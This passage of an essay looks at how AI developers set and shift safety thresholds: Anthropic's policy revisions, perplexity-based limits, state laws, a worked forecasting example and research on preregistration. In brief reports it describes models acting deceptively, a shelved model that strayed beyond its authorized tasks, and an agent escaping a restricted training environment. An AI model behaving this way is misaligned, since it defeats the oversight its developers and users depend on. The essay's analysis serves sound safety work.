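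The promise at the higher threshold is clearly weaker than it was. In March 2025, a model that reached that threshold would have required safeguards beyond Level 3. By July 2026, Anthropic's own plan was to apply protection "at least as strong" as Level 3 to more kinds of requests, and to advise policymakers about the most worrying threats. The stronger security, roughly enough to stop most operations by leading state hackers, had moved to the list of recommendations for the industry.

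The threshold also changed in May 2026. A model must now "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed to develop a new weapon, meaning that a well-funded team could do with the model what would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. This is more precise than "substantial help," and in one respect stricter on Anthropic, because the team need not belong to a state. But a model that greatly speeds up a weapons program without replacing its specialists could have counted under the 2025 wording and might not count now. Anthropic said it changed the wording to better match the threat it is worried about.

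GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company would not follow in practice. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On the second test for goalpost shifting, Anthropic does much better here than in 2025, because it stated what it had promised and why it was withdrawing it. But it kept the promises it could meet and withdrew the ones that might have forced it to stop, which are the ones an outsider would mainly want a precommitment for.

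One of the people who developed capability-threshold policies with METR in 2023 recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a main aim was to make companies work urgently on safeguards, since they could not train the next model without them. Anthropic now tries to get the same effect with nonbinding public goals. In February 2026 it set a goal of building, by January 1, 2027, a system that could find ways around its filters for biological and chemical weapons at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it reached this goal on October 6, though Anthropic judged the result itself.

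The company also still promises to discuss, in regular risk reports, whether it thinks it has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. If it wants to continue mainly because other developers are just as dangerous, its board and a separate trust must approve. Finally, it promises to delay a model that could automate AI research, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

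That research threshold has been harder to define than the biological one. Anthropic revised it in April 2026 and again in July, when it specified that AI progress must actually double, so merely preventing a slowdown would not meet the threshold. In November, METR estimated that progress at the company had about doubled. That month, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. According to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei announced on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Since April, the policy had stated explicitly that the company could pause even when no commitment required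 it to.

Some critics think that arguing over these documents misses the larger change. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* asks what people would have written in 2020, and suggests that they would have demanded a pause once AI behaved deceptively or pretended to share its makers' aims. Models have since done these things, or come close, and development has continued. The argument is uncomfortable for developers, but the commitment is hypothetical. Someone choosing a threshold in hindsight knows which ones AI has crossed, and may forget other tests that people would have proposed in 2020 but that turned out to be poor signs of danger. The argument is strongest against anyone who said beforehand that such behavior would be a reason to stop.

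### OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, a developer's own standards stopped a release. Reuters reported on September 28, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

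This standard concerned the model's behavior, so it was not a capability threshold. The decision still required a sacrifice, since OpenAI had a finished model and a planned date, and it is better evidence that the company takes its standards seriously than any wording in a framework. It also suggests that developers find it easier to act on bad behavior they have observed than on a capability they can't rule out.

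OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Its engineers may have fixed the problems, or its managers may have become more willing to accept them. To tell which happened, an outsider would need both models' results on the same tests and the pass mark OpenAI had set before the first model failed.

### A common limit measured by perplexity

A standard that one company sets for itself does not bind its competitors. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They argued that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026),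 in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI had paused work on its strongest models in September because an AI agent had broken out of a restricted training environment.

The suggested yardstick came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Perplexity measures how well it does this. The calculation uses the probability, p, that the model gave to each word fragment that actually came next:

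loss = average of −log(p)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of 50% would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. A lower score is better.

OpenAI tests its models on its own internal code, which it keeps out of the training data. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss, a measure of prediction error, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical problems. Assuming the loss uses natural logarithms, as is standard, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next fragment of code rose from about 37% to 47%. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects the next important range to be a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, which corresponds to a probability of about 50%. Under his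 proposal, developers would not cross the first limit until they could monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a specific milestone.

A threshold on this measure leaves less room for argument than one based on whether a model gives a novice "significant help," because anyone can see that 0.69 is lower than 0.70. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for one of several measures. He quotes a METR employee who thinks it is much better than limiting computing power, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount.

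Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea on December 4 and published his own company's figures. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, sees three problems with using loss as a limit. The first is that it misses everything a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for good answers. Kaplan compared several OpenAI models using Anthropic's internal index of overall ability. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the scores, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that o3's loss was about the same as GPT-4o's:

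| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower | 137 |

A limit set between GPT-4.5's loss and that of the others would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily cheat by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model remains just as capable. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more likely to produce models with the wrong aims. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

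The size of the first problem can be partly measured. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied models that anyone can download and found that, among those with equal perplexity, ability still rose about half as fast as it did at the frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the figure would carry over exactly, and a cap would give companies a reason to put all their effort into methods it doesn't restrict.

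The figures are also hard to compare, because each company measures loss on its own code, and some code is more predictable. Kaplan also wants to track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what people fear. But Anthropic had to redefine the last one twice in four months for its own policy, so adding it would bring back the arguments that perplexity was meant to avoid.

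OpenAI's proposal has a similar gap. Altman and Brockman did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Pachocki's condition for passing a limit is a monitoring milestone, which the companies would need to define as exactly as the loss. Otherwise they could agree on when to stop but not on when to resume. Kaplan does propose outside checks, including evaluators who work inside the companies.

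### What state laws require

For now, a developer that breaks its own framework may be breaking California law. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, including how they define and assess their thresholds, and to follow it. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), the law will also require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks, and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue.

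Neither law tells a developer where to put a threshold or prevents it from moving one. In California, a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This rules out silent changes, which helps because people can only accuse a company of shifting its standard if they know what the standard was. But a company that expects a model to cross a threshold can legally raise the threshold first and explain why. It also has a reason to write vague promises, because the state can more easily punish it for breaking precise ones.

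The law may cover a different document from the one the public argues about. Anthropic meets these requirements through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, so changing the policy does not automatically change the company's legal obligations.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes principles for new legislation and points out that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. The laws in California and New York mostly rely on developers being willing. Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). But if auditors compare a company's conduct only with its current framework, the company could loosen a threshold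 one month and pass its audit the next.

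## How to write a threshold that is hard to move

Two people arguing about AI can escape a promise as easily as a company can if either is free to decide later what the promise meant. They can remove most of that freedom by agreeing on eight things before the evidence comes in.

### The procedure

1. Name the claim and the people making the promise. "AI is dangerous" covers too much to test, and a whole camp can't promise anything. The two biosecurity surveys could not show whether specialists had shifted their standard, because the second panel had different members.

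2. Choose an observation that the two sides expect with different probabilities. The authors of "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" mostly found events that both camps thought likely, so the outcome could not favor either. It is not enough to disagree about how much the event matters, which *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* distinguishes from disagreeing about how likely it is.

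3. Write resolution criteria that a stranger could apply. Marcus and Brundage required "reliable" work in their bet but set no error rate, so the judges will have to invent one. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, drafted several wordings of each forecasting question and looked for events that would wrongly count as a yes or a no. Small differences matter. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, describe two language models that wrote nearly the same question about jewels stolen from the Louvre. One asked whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and the other whether they would arrest and charge one. A prediction market on the return of the jewels moved sharply when police arrested two suspects. It hardly moved when the charges came four days later, so the stricter question missed the news.

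4. Name an adjudicator who has no stake, and a substitute in case that person drops out. Scott Alexander misjudged his own bet in his favor, and AI developers judge their own thresholds. If there is money involved, a third party should hold it, since the two Russian physicists who lost to James Annan simply didn't pay.

5. Have each person give a forecast for every outcome, including the dull ones. People readily say what would alarm them and forget to say what would reassure them. Someone should also check the arithmetic, because McCaslin and colleagues found that forecasters often began with impossible combinations. Nobody can fill in the other side's numbers for them, either. The same researchers asked colleagues who knew the concerned experts well to guess which questions those experts would find informative. The guesses were poor. One question that the researchers had drawn at random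 from the bottom half of the list came second among the experts' questions for 2030.

6. Set a date. Without one, a danger can stay a few years away forever. An early date has a cost, though. McCaslin and colleagues' concerned experts expected to learn about nine times as much from questions about 2050 to 2070 as from questions about 2030. A pair can deal with this by agreeing on a small change of view at an early date and a larger one later.

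7. Decide what happens if the test goes out of date. Four new leading models came out while Active Site was running its laboratory trial. The pair can require whichever model leads on a certain day, name a substitute test, or agree to cancel, but they have to choose before they see a result. *Declining trends in adolescent alcohol consumption and related harms* describes a review of teenage drinking whose authors left out data from 2020 onward because of the pandemic. The decision was reasonable, but they made it after preregistering, and their data file notes that it changed the direction of some results. The published article mentions the cutoff but not those changes.

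8. Publish the commitment where nobody can quietly edit it. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, looked up 38 preregistered plans in psychology and could not tell which document was the final plan for four of them. A forecasting site can also serve as the record. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) asks visitors for their forecast of extinction from AI under each answer to four of McCaslin and colleagues' questions.

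### A worked example with invented numbers

In this invented example, Nora and Sam disagree about how likely it is that people using AI will cause an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people by the end of 2035. Nora, who is concerned, says 20%, and Sam, a skeptic, says 1%.

They agree to rely on a trial like Active Site's but about four times as large, with 300 novices who have AI and 300 who have only the internet. The trial must use the model that leads on January 1, 2028, without its safety filters, and report by the end of that year. A virologist they both trust will apply the criteria. The result is the difference between the two groups in the share of people who complete all the core tasks. A gain of 15 percentage points or more counts as large, and 5 to 15 points counts as small. Anything less, including a loss, counts as no clear gain.

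The trial has to be this big for the categories to mean much. Suppose 6.6% of people succeed without AI, as in Active Site's trial. If AI made no difference, the trial would have less than a 1% chance of showing a gain of 5 points or more. If the true gain were 10 points, the result would have about a 95% chance of falling in the middle category.

Nora and Sam each state how likely every outcome is if the claim is true and if it is false. The other rows follow from those numbers:

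| | Large gain | Small gain | No clear gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora: chance if the claim is true | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| Nora: chance if it is false | 20% | 35% | 45% |
| Nora: overall chance | 26% | 35% | 39% |
| Nora's forecast afterwards | 38.5% | 20% | 7.7% |
| Sam: chance if the claim is true | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| Sam: chance if it is false | 5% | 25% | 70% |
| Sam: overall chance | 5.5% | 25.1% | 69.4% |
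| Sam's forecast afterwards | 9.2% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Gap in points (19 today) | 29.3 | 18.6 | 7.5 |

For example, Nora gives a 0.20 × 0.50 = 10% chance to the claim being true and the trial finding a large gain. She gives a 0.80 × 0.20 = 16% chance to the claim being false and the trial finding a large gain. The trial therefore has a 26% chance of finding a large gain, and if it does, her forecast that the claim is true becomes 10/26, or 38.5%.

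A large gain would widen the gap from 19 points to 29, even though it would multiply Sam's odds by 10 and Nora's by only 2.5. Sam's odds would rise more because he had been much surer that a large gain would not happen in a safe world. If the trial found no clear gain, the gap would shrink to 7.5 points, almost entirely because Nora had moved. When each weights the three outcomes by their own probabilities, Nora expects a gap of about 17 points and Sam expects one of about 11, so both have a reason to want the trial.

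A small gain is the result both sides would be most tempted to claim as a victory. Nora has already said it would not change her forecast, and Sam has said it would barely change his.

If the trial finds no clear gain by the date, Nora has to announce that her forecast has fallen to 7.7%. She also has to say that she had put the chance of some gain at 61% and that the trial did not find one. She should stop citing exam scores from that generation of models as evidence that they can turn novices into virus makers. She does not have to concede that AI is safe, that trained biologists gain nothing from it, or that later models will fail too. If she thinks the models of 2030 would do better, she can make that a new prediction with its own date, but doing so does not return her original forecast to 20%.

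If nobody finishes such a trial by the end of 2028, the commitment lapses, so Sam can't count the lack of a finished trial as a null result and Nora can't say the test is still pending. The virologist can also cancel the test if it has become pointless, for instance because robots do most laboratory work, but only before anyone has seen the results.

### How often people keep to a written plan

Preregistration has a longer record than any kind of commitment about AI, and scientists often depart from their plans without saying so. Claesen and colleagues looked up the plans for articles that had earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*, and found 27 that were clear and detailed enough to compare with the published study. Two studies followed their plan completely, and one disclosed every departure. The other 24 had at least one undisclosed departure, most often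 in the statistical analysis or the rules for excluding participants.

Other checks have given similar results. Sandoval-Lentisco, Tortajada and colleagues (2025), in *Preregistration of Psychology Meta-Analyses*, examined 100 preregistered studies that pooled earlier research. All of them departed from their plans, a median of nine times, and most departures were undisclosed. In *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals*, only 28% of the papers checked had kept to the plan or disclosed every departure. Practice may not be improving. Van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, in *The potential of preregistration in psychology*, checked 300 studies and found no difference over time in how consistent they were with their plans.

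These counts make scientists look less honest than they probably are. Authors told Claesen and colleagues that they had made changes at reviewers' request, made mistakes, or thought a detail too minor to mention. One team planned to test 80 children, tested 81, and disclosed the difference. A scientist suggests in The Transmitter's *Null and noteworthy* that busy researchers probably don't make small departures a priority. Sandoval-Lentisco and colleagues also counted any decision that appeared only in the final article as a departure. They checked 23 decisions, and the plans covered a median of just 13, so many of the nine departures may be gaps in the plan rather than broken promises.

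It is less clear whether preregistration changes what scientists find. *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, by van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar ones that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples but about the same share of statistically significant results. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) found a large difference in parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic powers, where 16% of results were significant in preregistered studies and 46.6% in others. Researchers who choose to preregister may be more careful anyway, so preregistration may not explain all of these differences.

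*Restriction of Researcher Degrees of Freedom Through the Psychological Research Preregistration-Quantitative Template* reports that more detailed forms and peer review both help people write tighter plans. But 14 of the 19 published articles in that study still contained undeclared departures from their plans, so someone also has to check. Association for Psychological Science's *When Things Don’t Go According to Plan* reports that *Psychological Science* has dropped its badge and will scrutinize preregistered studies more closely instead. In a dispute about AI, the adjudicator has to compare the result with the plan. This should be easier than in psychology, because a commitment like Nora and Sam's depends on one number and one date, while an experiment involves dozens of decisions.

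### Finding a question worth the trouble

A commitment that is impossible to evade is still useless if the answer to its question would not change anyone's mind. To find better questions, McCaslin and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. They asked each person for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would significantly change that person's forecast of extinction from AI by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters, all skeptics from the institute's 2023 study, then rated a selection of these alongside popular questions from forecasting sites.

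Questions about 2030 that came from the interviews had, on average, nine times the value of information (VOI) of popular questions. The best one was whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of ordinary life, for example by freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for a year. A popular question about language models playing chess had a VOI of zero.

The comparison rather favored the interviews. The people who wrote the popular questions weren't trying to write cruxes, and McCaslin and colleagues had already filtered their own 75 questions, partly with quick ratings from the same eight people. One person's strong opinion also raised the score of the question about shutting people out. The method takes a lot of work, and nobody yet knows whether the raters will change their forecasts as they said they would. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking them again once the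 2030 questions have answers.

Language models could make the search easier. Dai and colleagues gave eight models 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and asked for one crux per question that would be settled within 30 days. They scored each crux by how far the market's forecast moved between the day before the crux was settled and the day after. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, averaging 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a moment picked at random and 0.129 for the largest movement in each period. Only three of the models clearly beat random timing. But scores rose with general ability, and companies have since released stronger models, so these results probably understate what AI can do now.

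When two models wrote very similar questions with numerical thresholds, the thresholds differed 84% of the time. A person who asks a model for a crux should therefore treat its threshold as a first draft.

A model may also be wrong about what its own forecasts depend on. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had a model forecast each of 59 college basketball games nine times and looked for factual questions on which its forecasts disagreed. They compared these questions with the cruxes the model had named in advance, after grouping those that meant the same thing. Only 13% of the groups contained both a named crux and a question on which the forecasts disagreed, compared with the 39% that random labeling would have produced. Before a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, for example, the model named free-throw shooting as a crux, but its forecasts disagreed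 about matters such as whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

Most of these tests used small models, and Reber and colleagues did not check which cruxes mattered most to the forecasts. Their advice to generate many forecasts and compare them, instead of asking the model what matters, is still useful. The 2023 study suggested that people may have a similar weakness.

Language models have already helped in one dispute between scientists. Two camps disagreed about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display, and whether they overestimate more when the faces belong to a minority in their own community. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used language models to extract the competing claims and draft experiments, then refined the drafts and ran two preregistered studies. People overestimated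 more when the faces belonged to a minority in their own community, and the camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged.

Mellers and colleagues did not compare this collaboration with one that had no AI, so the models may not be why it went well. They also suggest that a model can act as an impartial observer. That may be true in a dispute about faces, but in one about AI danger, either side could reasonably object to a model built by a company with a stake in the answer.

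### Objections

When a threshold is public, a developer that wants to avoid expensive safeguards can train its model to score just below the threshold, or delay the test. The adjudicator can prevent some of this by publishing the rule but keeping the test tasks secret. To prove later that nobody changed the tasks, the adjudicator can also publish a digital fingerprint of them, a short code that would come out differently if anyone altered the file. Secrecy doesn't help if the developer refuses access to the unfiltered model, so the commitment should list refusal as a separate outcome and state its consequence.

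Another complaint is that any test measures a proxy. The trial tests whether novices can make a harmless virus in a laboratory, while the concern is that terrorists could carry out an attack. Forecasters can account for this difference. If Nora thinks the trial is weak evidence about real attacks, she should give each outcome nearly the same probability whether the claim is true or false. Her forecast would then barely fall after a null result and barely rise after a large gain, so she can't dismiss the trial as a poor proxy only when the result goes against her.

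Nora and Sam have only agreed on when to change their minds, so they can act much earlier. They may need to, because the epidemic might come before the trial that would have predicted it, and waiting for proof could be fatal. Suppose the epidemic would do $1 trillion of damage and a $1 billion safeguard would halve its probability. At Sam's estimate of 1%, the safeguard prevents $5 billion of expected damage, so he should support it today. Even at the 0.2% he would hold after a null result, it would roughly pay for itself. People can also put safeguards in place first and agree on which results would justify removing them. None of this helps with a catastrophe that gives no warning. Someone who expects that kind should say so, and then can't count smaller incidents as confirmation.

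The last objection is that a fixed threshold can stop people from learning. Claesen and colleagues agree that following a flawed plan exactly is bad judgment, and Willroth and Atherton (2024) note that scientists sometimes have good reasons to depart from a plan but no standard way to report it. A simple rule would be to announce the result under the old threshold before arguing for a new one. People will follow it only if being honest doesn't hurt them too much. In the *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research*, 45% of researchers who had never preregistered worried that departing from a plan would make their study less credible. Among those who had preregistered, 17% said they had run into this problem. If opponents treat every disclosed change as an admission of guilt, the next person to change a threshold will have a good reason to hide it.
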